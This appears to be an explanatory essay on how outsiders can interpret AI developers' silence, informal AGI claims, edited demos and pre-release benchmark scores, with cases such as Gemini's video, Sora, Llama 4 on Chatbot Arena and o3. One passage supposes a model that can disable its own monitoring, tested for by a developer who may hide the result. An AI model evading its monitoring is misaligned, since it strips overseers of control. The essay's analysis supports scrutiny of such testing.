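Readers can misjudge silence by being too suspicious as well as by being too trusting. If there is a 50% chance that the developer has a result, a reader who ignores the silence and keeps an estimate of 50 is off by about 9 points, while a reader who has learned about unraveling and assumes the worst is off by 41. At 90%, their errors are similar, at 26 and 24 points respectively. Assuming the worst is clearly the better rule of thumb only when outsiders are nearly certain that the developer has a result.

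A developer's reputation doesn't help much in interpreting its silence. Smith shows that if quality follows a bell curve, the chance that a company discloses doesn't depend on the average or spread of quality. Investors compare news with what they already expected, so a developer with a famous record has as much reason to hide a disappointing result as an obscure developer does.

Smith suggests that this version of the theory fits drug companies, whose clinical trials produce verifiable results at times investors can't predict. Tests of AI models are similar in that respect. Smith thinks costs are the more likely explanation for silence when managers clearly have the information, for example when companies redact contracts they must file.

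The same problem arises with witnesses. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, a 2016 paper by Hummel, Morgan and Stocken, discusses the testimony of Alberto Gonzales, a former US attorney general whose motives the economists still found unclear some ten years later. His listeners had to judge both what had happened and how much he knew about it. Outsiders face the same two uncertainties when a developer doesn't say whether its model can, for example, disable its own monitoring, because the developer may have tested for this and disliked the result, or may never have tested for it.

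### Claims that nobody can check

The models so far assume that the developer can prove whatever it discloses. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, defended that assumption by noting that managers acquire much of their private information by reading and drafting budgets. An auditor could presumably read those budgets, or a developer's test logs. But a developer can call its unreleased model "a big step up" without showing anyone the logs. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who calls himself the best ulcer doctor in the world, a claim patients can't verify, partly because he hasn't said what "best" means.

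*Cheap talk* is a statement that costs nothing to make and that the audience can't check. If every developer wants investors to think as highly of its model as possible, each will make whichever claim impresses investors most, and investors will learn nothing from it, however specific it sounds.

Cheap talk can still inform people if the speaker wants to exaggerate only a little. Crawford and Sobel worked out how much information it can convey in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their best-known example, the speaker wants the audience to believe in a value slightly above the true one, and loses if the audience's belief is too far above or below that target. A developer might be in this position with customers, who will pay more for a better model but cancel their contracts if it falls well short of what they expected.

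Suppose each developer would like customers to overestimate its model by $b$ points, and can call the model either "modest" or "strong". If developers below some boundary $t$ say "modest" and those above it say "strong", customers will believe $t/2$ after the first word and $(t+100)/2$ after the second. A developer exactly at the boundary would like them to believe $t+b$. It is indifferent between the two words if that wish lies halfway between the two beliefs:

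$$t+b=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t}{2}+\frac{t+100}{2}\right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad t=50-2b.$$

If $b$ is 10, the boundary is at 30. Customers believe 15 when they hear "modest" and 65 when they hear "strong". The developer at 30 would like them to believe 40, which is 25 points from both beliefs. Developers below 30 honestly say "modest" because customers would expect far too much of a "strong" model. "Strong" covers everything from 30 to 100, so customers who hear it learn much less than the developer knows. If $b$ is only 1, developers can credibly use up to seven grades. If $b$ is 25 or more, all developers say "strong" and customers learn nothing from it.

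Cheap talk is informative when a speaker wouldn't want the audience to believe the statement if it were false. A developer gains little by falsely telling customers that a model will be ready next month if they will be angry when it isn't. It has more to gain from a vague claim about a model that no customer will ever use, because nobody will be disappointed.

Having several audiences can also make talk more honest. A developer that worries about spurring on its rivals has less reason to exaggerate in public than in a private meeting with investors.

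### How people actually read silence

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unraveling in the laboratory. A sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully or stay silent. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more the closer their guess was, and senders earned more the higher the guess was. In theory, a sender should report any number from 2 upwards, and a receiver who hears nothing should guess 1.

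Senders reported favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, which was mostly good judgement. If receivers who hear nothing guess 2.5 on average, for example, a sender holding a 2 does better by keeping quiet. How much senders withheld was strongly related to what they thought receivers would guess, and on average they were right about that. It was the receivers who departed from the theory, because many of them weren't sceptical enough about silence.

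A small change to the apparatus above shows how far such trusting people can stop unraveling. Suppose a fraction $s$ of investors ignore silence and go on valuing the model at 50, while the rest reason correctly. If the valuation is the average of their opinions, the cutoff solves

$$T=50s+(1-s)\frac{T}{2} \quad\Rightarrow\quad T=\frac{100s}{1+s}.$$

If one investor in five is trusting, developers can safely hide anything below about 17, and if one in two is, they can hide anything below 33. So a minority of trusting investors is enough to let developers hide a fair amount of bad news, even though disclosure is free and everyone knows the developer is informed.

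The receivers had an easier task than most people who follow AI news, because they knew that the sender had seen a number and that any report of it was true. But Jin and colleagues found the lack of scepticism when receivers did not get repeated feedback, so people who regularly find out what was withheld might learn to interpret silence better. Professional investors get some of this feedback when companies publish their accounts. Outsiders seldom find out what a developer left unsaid about a model that it never released, so they have few chances to learn. A column on VoxEU, an economics site, concluded that policymakers should help customers understand what silence can mean.

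Evidence from real companies is less one-sided. Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Ma and Marinovic, who found that managers forecast bad news more often than theories of voluntary disclosure can explain. Managers who cared only about today's share price would volunteer less of it. Smith offers several possible reasons, including that managers want a reputation for being forthcoming and fear that investors will sue over news that came out late. Both could apply to AI developers, so a developer may reveal a problem even when it doesn't have to.

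Smith also mentions Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina's 2021 study of conference calls, which found that managers sometimes refuse to answer questions about amounts of money, places and times. The researchers attributed these refusals to a reluctance to reveal information that competitors could use. Such refusals are at least easy to notice, because someone has asked the question.

### Silence about unreleased models

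Outsiders often don't know that an unreleased model exists, so they can't treat the developer's silence about it as bad news. Before the leak of March 2026, for example, nobody but Anthropic and the people it had told could have wondered why the company had published no safety results for Mythos. Like the trusting investors above, people who don't notice a silence go on believing what they believed before. If nine in ten don't notice, the cutoff in the formula is 47, and developers can hide nearly everything that is worse than average.

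The same applies to tests and incidents involving a publicly known model. Without Mythos 5's published complaint, readers of Anthropic's August risk report would not have known that an incident was missing.

Outsiders also can't be sure that a developer has a result to hide, and the developer has some control over whether it does. Skipping tests on a model it doesn't plan to release, as Anthropic reportedly did with Model 2, is a plausible way to save effort. But a developer that expected bad results could skip the same tests and then say truthfully that it had nothing to report. In the table above, this would mean choosing a low $p$. Scepticism about silence can even encourage developers to skip tests, because a developer that will have to publish whatever it finds has a reason not to test.

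Unraveling should work best where a developer has established a routine. Suppose it has published results from the same hacking test in the system cards of five models in a row and omits them for the sixth. Most innocent explanations are weak in this case, because readers know that the model exists and that the developer knows how to run the test, and one more score would probably reveal little to rivals about how the developer trained the model. A developer can create the same conditions by announcing, before it trains a model, which tests it will run and when it will publish the results. Readers can then see every gap, including missing results for models that the developer decides not to release.

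Even when a gap is conspicuous, readers can't tell whether the missing result would have been strong or weak. A developer might drop a hacking test because the new model did worse than the old one, which would disappoint investors, or because it did so well that regulators would step in.

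## Remarks and teaser demos

Developers often first disclose an unreleased model informally, in an interview, a social media post or a short video. These disclosures probably reach more people than any risk report does.

### "AGI has been achieved internally"

On September 18, 2023, an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples posted "AGI has been achieved internally", which readers took to be about OpenAI. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Most people didn't believe the post, according to *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally*, an essay written soon afterwards in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge.

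About a week later, Sam Altman wrote the same sentence in a comment on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for speculation about runaway AI progress. Hours earlier, OpenAI had announced that ChatGPT would be able to "see, hear and speak", according to The Independent's *ChatGPT boss says he’s created human-level AI, then says he’s ‘just memeing’*. Altman then edited the comment to say he was joking and that "when AGI is achieved it will not be announced with a Reddit comment."

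Outsiders couldn't have tested the sentence even if Altman had meant it. People disagree about what AGI is, and OpenAI's charter, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", doesn't specify how much work counts as "most" or who measures it. Neither Altman nor the anonymous account offered evidence, such as a sample of the system's output. Both risked little by being wrong, since the account's owner could start again under another name and Altman could say he was joking.

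Exclusivity deals with Microsoft bound OpenAI until it officially declared that it had achieved AGI, according to The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’*. Microsoft would therefore have had strong reason to dispute a false formal declaration, unlike a Reddit comment.

The comment was therefore cheap talk, and it should have barely changed an outsider's beliefs. A chief executive who really had AGI might have been either less or more likely to make the joke.

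### How an anonymous insider builds a record

Some people took the Jimmy Apples account seriously because it had been right before. The Algorithmic Bridge credited it with predicting GPT-4's release date and mentioning an OpenAI project called Gobi months before the news site The Information reported on it. One amateur investigator concluded that the account belonged to a credible insider. A sceptic replied that the account deleted its posts every few months, so the evidence for its record came from copies other people kept. He added that a trick common among sports fans on Twitter could explain some of the successes.

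Someone can appear to know release dates in advance by making many predictions and deleting the failures. Suppose someone with few followers writes fourteen posts, each naming a different day in the next two weeks as the release date of a new model. When the model comes out on one of those days, they delete the thirteen wrong posts. Anyone who then visits the account finds one correct prediction, time-stamped before the release. After repeating this for three launches, the account has a perfect record, though its owner never knew any of the dates in advance. Screenshots by other people are of limited help in detecting this, because people are more likely to save and share a prediction that came true.

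Posting many guesses in advance works badly when there are too many possible answers to cover. Nobody could have posted every possible codename, so the early mention of Gobi, if the copies are genuine, is much better evidence of inside knowledge than the release date is. But someone can pick up a project's name from gossip without knowing how well the system works.

The sceptic also objected to counting as a success the claim that GPT-5 had finished training in October 2022 with 125 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and a claim about when a secret training run ended is nearly as hard to check as a claim about AGI. To test whether such an account is reliable, a reader could start saving all of its posts now and score them in a year.

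### Staff hints and the "100x" correction

OpenAI staff have also made such claims under their own names. In December 2024, a few days after the full release of o1, employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that in his opinion OpenAI had already achieved AGI. He explained that he meant "better than most humans at most tasks", as Al-Sibai reported in *OpenAI Employee Says They’ve "Already Achieved AGI"*. The public could at least use the model he was talking about, but he had chosen a definition that it might meet.

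A larger rumour followed in January 2025, when OpenAI was testing a new model, o3, and staff had been posting teasers about the company's reasoning models. Some readers concluded that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the AI writer Gwern Branwen encouraged the rumour by arguing that o3's progress might explain why OpenAI's staff seemed "almost euphorically" optimistic. He thought the company might have reached the point where its models could take over AI research.

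Altman answered that OpenAI would not deploy AGI the next month, "nor have we built it", and told people to cut their expectations by "100x". A few days earlier, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained about "vague AI hype" and said plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

Altman's denial deserves more weight than the teasers. It was a plain statement about what existed, many of his employees knew whether it was true, and it dampened excitement that probably helped the company. He did have another motive for lowering expectations, since people who expect superintelligence will find almost any product disappointing. But he was hardly discouraging optimism in general, because he had written that same month that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. His "100x" can't be taken literally because expectations have no unit.

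### An internal AGI by the end of 2026

In February 2026 Altman said that the technology OpenAI was using internally had sped up its research so much that AGI was "pretty close". The Decoder interpreted this as suggesting that the company had models beyond its public ones (*OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns "the world is not prepared"*). In July he said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Fortune, 2026).

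Altman went further in an interview for Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, which TIME published on August 26. He expected that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system it would call AGI, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026). Mark Chen, who leads the company's research, put OpenAI about 80% of the way to AGI. Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) pointed out that no scale exists for measuring this.

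Altman's forecast has a deadline, but OpenAI would decide whether the system qualified and might never release it. Infobae reported that Altman himself would consider the system AGI, while eWeek reported that the company would. If OpenAI announced in December that it had succeeded, outsiders would be about as unable to check as they were in 2023.

Within days of the interview, Altman told another podcast that AGI was "at best" a very poorly defined term and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". The quotation appears in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, a repost of a Guardian report. On September 3, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched GPT-6 Astra and closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." According to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra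 debuts*, he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* noted that the company's launch materials made no such claim.

By then, claiming AGI had fewer consequences for OpenAI. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term and that using it had no downside. Astra was also stronger than any model OpenAI had released before, which may also explain the claim's timing.

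The Algorithmic Bridge predicted in 2023 that someone with authority, most likely Altman, would soon make the AGI claim in earnest, and that outside researchers would be unable to refute it without access to the system. Brockman made the claim three years later, as a personal opinion. Many customers could try Astra within days, but using it can't settle whether it is AGI because its makers won't define the term.

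By early December, OpenAI did not appear to have announced the internal system that Altman had forecast, but he was already talking about the next models. At an Amazon Web Services (AWS) conference on December 1, he said that they would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). TechRadar's *The rate of change has really been astonishing* (2026) quoted him as saying "like the smartest thing in the universe", but softened this to "could be" in its opening line. Readers of different reports therefore got claims of different strength from the same sentence. The conference was also a sales event, and OpenAI and AWS announced a bigger partnership that day.

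OpenAI has sometimes made firmer public statements. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* reported that in October 2025 Altman set the goal of a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and said the company would define what that means instead of trying to satisfy everyone with a definition of AGI. In an essay of November 30, 2026, OpenAI promised to publish its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, so outsiders will at least notice if the updates stop. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) says the company made this promise even though the numbers are competitively sensitive.

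Some of the vaguer remarks turn out to be true. Altman said in February that OpenAI would have "extremely capable models soon", and Astra arrived about seven months later. But a leading developer nearly always has a better model on the way, so a reader who had never heard the remark would have expected much the same.

### What goes into a demo

A demo's makers control nearly everything about it. They choose the tasks, so a model that can do five tasks out of a hundred may look as capable as one that can do ninety-five. They decide how many takes to record and which one to show, and they can cut out waiting time and mistakes. People may also do some of the work off screen, such as rewording a request until it works or repairing the result.

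Google's video *Hands-on with Gemini*, from December 6, 2023, shows a person drawing a duck, shuffling cups and making hand gestures while a voice comments immediately, as though Gemini were watching and listening. Google later told Bloomberg that it had made the video by giving the model still frames from the footage and typed prompts. In a note under the video, Google disclosed that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but not that the spoken conversation had never taken place.

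Google published many of the real prompts in a blog post on the same day. In the video, the model appears to recognize a game of rock, paper, scissors from watching the hands. In the blog post, the model got a picture showing all three gestures and the question "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." Recognizing the game is easier with that prompt, though still an achievement. A Google executive defended the video as an illustration of what people could build with Gemini, and said the prompts and outputs were real but shortened.

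Gemini Ultra, the largest version, reached paying customers in February 2024. They could upload a picture and ask about it, but they couldn't chat with a model about a live feed from their camera. Google began to offer that to subscribers in the spring of 2025, more than a year after the video.

### Sora and the discarded footage

OpenAI took more care with its preview of Sora, a model that generates video from a written description, on February 15, 2024. It said that the clips on its page were unmodified Sora output, and it included some failures, such as a man running the wrong way on a treadmill. Altman also invited people on Twitter to suggest scenes and posted results the same day. This gave OpenAI less control over the choice of tasks, although Altman still picked which suggestions to answer and which results to post.

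OpenAI didn't say how many clips it had generated to get the ones it showed. The best clue comes from Shy Kids, a Toronto film-making group that had early access to Sora and used it to make *Air Head*, a short film of about 80 seconds. Patrick Cederberg of Shy Kids told the visual-effects site fxguide that, at a guess, the group had generated 300 times as much footage as it used, which would be nearly seven hours of video.

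The group also edited the footage it kept. Sora had trouble keeping the balloon the same from shot to shot and sometimes put a face on it, so the film-makers corrected the images afterwards. *Air Head*, taken as a sample of Sora's output, therefore partly reflects the work of skilled editors.

The 300-to-1 ratio suggests how much footage a customer with a particular scene in mind would have to generate to get a result as good as the film. It isn't a failure rate, since film-makers who use cameras also discard most of their footage, often because a good shot doesn't suit the story. The ratio also doesn't apply to the clips in OpenAI's February preview, which may have needed far fewer attempts.

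When OpenAI released Sora to paying users in December 2024, it gave them a faster version called Sora Turbo. Users could make clips of up to 20 seconds, while the preview had shown clips of up to a minute. OpenAI warned that the model often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long durations. By August 2026 the company was winding down the Sora app to concentrate on products such as its coding agent, according to eWeek. Because that decision was about priorities, it isn't evidence that the original clips were misleading.

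### Astra before its launch

OpenAI let TIME watch a customer demonstration of Astra before releasing the model. Sixteen AI agents divided up a research-level mathematics problem and put together what Infobae called a possible proof. Astra also moved between desktop programs faster than a human, according to Altman. Fried reported that in a video for the September launch, Astra formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court. OpenAI also advertised a job search that took Astra 2 minutes 51 seconds and would take a person five hours.

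Reporters had to write about OpenAI's Astra before most people could try it. According to *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026), OpenAI announced the model in a closed briefing and had given at least one outlet its launch materials in advance. The materials called Astra "the world’s best computer use model."

OpenAI's own test results give a better idea of what a customer could expect. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well a model operates a computer, Astra completed 72.6% of the work and took about 40 minutes per task. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate workflows with many steps, it scored 41.4%. These tasks differ from those in the demos, but a customer who gave Astra a similar workflow should have been prepared for it to fail. Astra still improved on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both tests. Sol scored 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and took 75 minutes per task,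 and it scored 18.1% on AutomationBench.

Outside testers at first saw less progress overall. Goldstuck writes in *AI is now superior to humans* that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, initially ranked Astra level with Sol on its general index and behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. A few days later the company revised the index, and Astra then tied with Fable 5.1 for first place. Goldstuck noted that Astra had improved much more in coding and computer use than in general, and the demos had concentrated on computer use.

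Goldstuck also asked why OpenAI hadn't let reporters question Astra at the briefing. In an unscripted session, the reporters would have chosen the tasks, and OpenAI couldn't have edited out mistakes. But OpenAI could still have rehearsed with likely questions, and reporters would have learned little about a model meant for long jobs from a few minutes of conversation.

### What one instance proves

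An unedited demo proves that the model produced the result at least once, which can matter a great deal when people doubt that the result is possible. Even if OpenAI picked the best clips for its Sora preview, the main news was that a model could at least occasionally generate a coherent minute of video. Developers can often make such successes more frequent with further work.

Editing a demo can remove even the evidence that the model produced the output once. If OpenAI had generated a thousand clips for every one it posted, Sora would still have made the posted clip. But the fluent spoken conversation in Google's video never happened, so the video didn't prove that Gemini could hold one. It's therefore more useful to ask whether the event in a demo took place as shown before asking how many attempts it took.

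A demo can also reveal weaknesses, since glitches in a company's best clips suggest that the rejected ones were worse. This doesn't apply to failures that a company includes on purpose, as OpenAI did with Sora.

Remarks are usually weaker evidence than demos of what a model can do, but both are good evidence of what a company wants people to believe. In December 2023, a year after ChatGPT's success, Google wanted people to see Gemini as a model that could watch and talk like a person. In 2026, OpenAI wanted customers to think of Astra as a colleague that could operate their software. Both companies later sold roughly that kind of product, so viewers could have learned more from these demos about the companies' plans than about how well the models worked at the time.

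## Benchmark scores announced before release

A developer makes many choices before it has a benchmark score to publish, and nearly all of them can raise the score without anyone saying anything false. The score still looks more reliable than a demo because it covers a whole set of tasks, including the ones the model failed.

### Choices behind a score

Near the end of training, a developer usually has several candidate versions of a model, tuned in slightly different ways. It can test them all and publish only the best one's score. It can also choose which benchmarks to report. Suppose its model is as good as a rival's, so that the winner on each benchmark is a coin toss. If the developer runs 20 benchmarks, it has an 87% chance of winning at least eight, and a chart showing only those wins would suggest a clear lead.

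More computing power can raise a score because recent models reason at length before they answer, and they usually do better when they can reason for longer. The developer can also let the model try each problem many times and submit its most common answer. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a benchmark in 30% of its attempts, with its mistakes scattered over many different wrong answers, and never solves any problem in the other half. With one attempt per problem, it will score about 15%. With 1,000 attempts per problem, the right answer will almost always be the most common one on the first half, so it will score about 50%. *Elicitation* is researchers' term for the prompting, tools, computing power and repeated attempts that a tester uses to get a result from a model.

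A *harness*, or scaffold, is the software that runs the model during a test, gives it tools and controls what it can remember. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, changing the harness alone changed GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Testers also sometimes leave out problems. OpenAI ran only 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems when it tested two of its models in 2025, because it had trouble with the computing environments. A model that solves 334 of those 477 problems scores 70%, but it would score 67% on the full 500 if it failed the 23 missing problems.

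Some benchmarks use another AI model to grade answers, and Epoch AI notes that the choice of grader can have a sizable effect. Grading mistakes can also make a model look worse than it is. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* recorded a fault in Epoch's own grader, and Epoch had to re-grade the solutions models had submitted to one problem.

These choices matter less on tests that are simple to run. Epoch found that developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, match the results of independent runs.

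### The best of many equally good versions

The effect of choosing among versions is easy to calculate if the versions are all equally good. Suppose a developer tests $n$ of them, and that their measured scores vary by luck around the same true score $\mu$ in a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected score of the best is

$$\mu + c_n\,\sigma,$$

where $c_n$ depends only on the number of versions.

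| Versions tested | Expected lead of the best over the true score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 standard deviations |
| 27 | 2.0 standard deviations |
| 100 | 2.5 standard deviations |

The figure for 27 can be checked roughly by hand. The best of 27 scores is below a given level only if all 27 are. For that to happen half the time, each score must have a $0.5^{1/27}\approx 0.975$ chance of being below the level, which on a bell curve is about 1.95 standard deviations above the mean. The average best score is slightly higher than this median.

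Suppose the true score is 50% and the standard deviation is 3 points. A developer that publishes the best of 27 results will report about 56%. The announcement can be entirely accurate, since that version did score 56% on that test. But if someone runs the same version again, it will score 50% on average.

A standard deviation of 3 points is plausible. Epoch ran one of OpenAI's open models on GPQA Diamond with various prompts and settings and got averages from 74% to 80%, which it attributed to chance because the test is short. On a test with four times as many questions, chance would produce half the spread, and the best of 27 would gain half as much. On a test of 43 problems, chance can produce a standard deviation of up to 7.6 points in a single run's score, so the best of 27 could gain 15 points.

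The gain grows slowly with the number of versions. In the example, going from 27 to 100 adds only another 1.5 points, and 1,000 versions would raise the expected result to about 60%. No developer could get from 50% to 80% this way. Luck can't explain a large enough jump, though it could still come from extra computing power or a better harness.

If the versions of a model differ in quality, the highest-scoring version is probably better than the others, although luck probably raised its score too. If the developer releases that version, customers will get part of the advertised gain.

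### Llama 4 and its private versions

Meta provided the best-documented example of testing many versions. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators, now called LMArena, turn the votes into scores using a statistical model that gives more credit for beating a strong opponent.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests, involving 243 models from 42 developers. To find privately tested models, they also sampled about 150 contests a day from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They found 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and 16 more on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. Google had ten, and academic laboratories had none. A company could publish only the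 score of the version it preferred.

How much Meta could have gained from this is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the process, but they report two results that are hard to reconcile: a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and a gain of about 50 points from testing 20. They also submitted the same model to the real site twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models in between. The margins of error were about plus or minus 20 points, so chance alone could explain the 17-point gap. When they submitted two different versions of a larger model, the scores were 1,059 and 1,097.

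LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena's analysis put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, falling towards zero as new votes come in. A technical note from the operators, *Feedback on Figure 7*, distinguishes luck from real differences between versions and argues that helping developers find their best version is part of a benchmark's job.

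The operators' estimate that luck could add 11 points is plausible. The best of 50 equally good versions should score about 2.25 standard deviations above their average, so an 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5 points, which is roughly what 3,000 votes should give. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, the standard deviation was closer to 10 points, if they reported the usual 95% margins. With that standard deviation, the best of 27 equally good versions would gain about 20 points. A gain of 100 points would require large real differences in how much voters like the versions.

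In that case the gain is real, but customers only benefit if the company releases the version that won. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), a survey of the models, reports that Meta entered an "experimental chat" version of Maverick on the leaderboard that differed from the one it released. The experimental version reached second place. When LMArena later added the released version, it ranked around 32nd. The operators could not have corrected this by collecting fresh votes, because the votes were for a model the public couldn't get.

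Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that Meta denied artificially boosting its results, but that its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later said the company had "fudged" them.

LMArena answered the criticism by promising that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that LMArena's first reply did not address what he found most interesting, the scores that stay hidden. If Meta had published all 27 scores, readers could have seen how much luck contributed to the best one and how well the other versions did. Singh and colleagues asked LMArena to require developers to publish all their scores. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard, but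 that has little bearing on whether the proposal would work.

### OpenAI's o3, from preview to release

OpenAI previewed o3, a model that reasons before it answers, on December 20, 2024, and released a model of the same name in April 2025. Outsiders tested both models on ARC-AGI-1. On FrontierMath, OpenAI tested the preview, and outsiders tested only the release. These two pairs of scores make o3 the best case for finding out why a score drops between preview and release.

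ARC-AGI-1 consists of puzzles in which a solver must work out a rule from a few examples. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs it, tested the o3 preview on 100 unpublished puzzles, so OpenAI could not have graded its own model leniently, but OpenAI chose the model and the amount of computing power. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7% with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize later estimated the cost at $26 per puzzle for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger one, whereas a person would do a puzzle for about $5.

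The released model scored much lower on the same benchmark. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41% at the low reasoning setting and 53% at the medium one. At the high setting, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82% of those right. Its score would have been about 30% if the missing answers had counted as wrong. Someone could have truthfully published the 82% to suggest that the released model was nearly as good as the preview. ARC Prize left the high-setting result off its leaderboard because the puzzles the model answered first tended to be the easy ones.

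OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the preview, tuned for chat and products. It also told ARC Prize that it had trained the preview on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles but had not trained the released model on them directly. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it helped. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* quotes ARC Prize as saying that every compute tier of the released model was smaller than the version it had tested in December.

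It is unclear from the published numbers how much of the 23-point drop, from 75.7% to 53%, came from using less computing power. In the preview, a 172-fold increase in computing power (about 7.4 doublings) added 11.8 points, or 1.6 points per doubling. At that rate, most of the drop must have come from the model. But the released model gained 12 points between the low and medium settings, while its cost per task roughly doubled on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor benchmark. Two more doublings at 12 points each would close the gap. The true rate is probably between these two, since extra computing power tends to help less as a score nears 100%. The released model also left seven puzzles unanswered at the medium setting, which explains at most 7 points of the drop.

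### FrontierMath and its sponsor

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems, many of them at research level. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced that the o3 preview had solved 25.2% of the problems, while other leading models solved less than 2%. Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released model in April and found that it solved about 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI's o3*.

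The problem set had also changed, from OpenAI's 180 problems to Epoch's 290, but that can't account for the whole drop. The preview's score means it solved about 45 of the 180. If the larger set included all of the earlier problems, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new one would still have scored 15.5%.

Elicitation was probably the main cause. Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, pointed out that OpenAI's announcement gave two scores for o3, one of 25% or more and one of 10% or less. The lower score is in line with what Epoch measured in April. OpenAI had therefore published the score customers could expect, but news coverage focused on the higher one. OpenAI's Mark Chen did warn during the preview that the higher score came from "aggressive test-time compute" settings, which use a great deal of computing power to answer questions.

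Scores for the smaller o3-mini support this explanation. OpenAI reported a FrontierMath score of 32% for the model, compared with Epoch's 11%, according to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*. Customers could already use o3-mini, so a difference between preview and product can't explain that gap. Glazer suggested that it might come from extreme computing power, tools, a better harness or a vote among many answers, and was fairly sure that the public couldn't get such results from the model.

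OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark. Its involvement became public only on the day it announced o3's score, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch AI explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the problems and solutions, except that it would not receive solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Under their agreement, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Epoch asked before the benchmark's launch in November and received permission shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known who was paying.

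A company that has the answers to a test could train its model on them, but the evidence mostly suggests that OpenAI did not. If it had done so routinely, its released models should also have done well when Epoch tested them. Glazer also read the high-scoring o3-mini run and described very long reasoning in which the model caught its own errors and backtracked, which it would hardly have needed to do with memorized answers. Outsiders had to rely on such clues because OpenAI and Epoch had told them so little when the score came out.

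The 25% score depended on money and favourable conditions, and it did not reflect the performance of the model that went on sale in April. Such scores were still achievable, and by September 2026 OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra on a corrected version of FrontierMath's hardest tier.

### Two gold medals at the Mathematical Olympiad

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. Both models solved five of the six problems and scored 35 of 42 points. The problems were new, so neither company could have trained its model on the solutions.

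The companies used different graders. OpenAI, which announced its result first, had three former Olympiad medallists grade each proof and required them to agree. Google DeepMind submitted its proofs to the contest's own coordinators, who graded them by the same standards as the students' work. A stricter grader could have changed OpenAI's result from gold to silver by taking off a single point, because its score of 35 was exactly the threshold for gold. But OpenAI published its proofs, so any competent mathematician could grade them again.

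Neither company disclosed how much computing power it had used. The mathematician Terence Tao, a former gold medallist, warned that results depend heavily on the format of the contest. He imagined a team leader who gives six students much more time, lets them work together, submits only their best solutions, and quietly withdraws the team if none is good enough. Students who could not win bronze under the normal rules might win gold this way. AI developers could likewise keep quiet about a poor result, so outsiders learned about the models that reached gold but couldn't know how many developers had tried the problems and done poorly.

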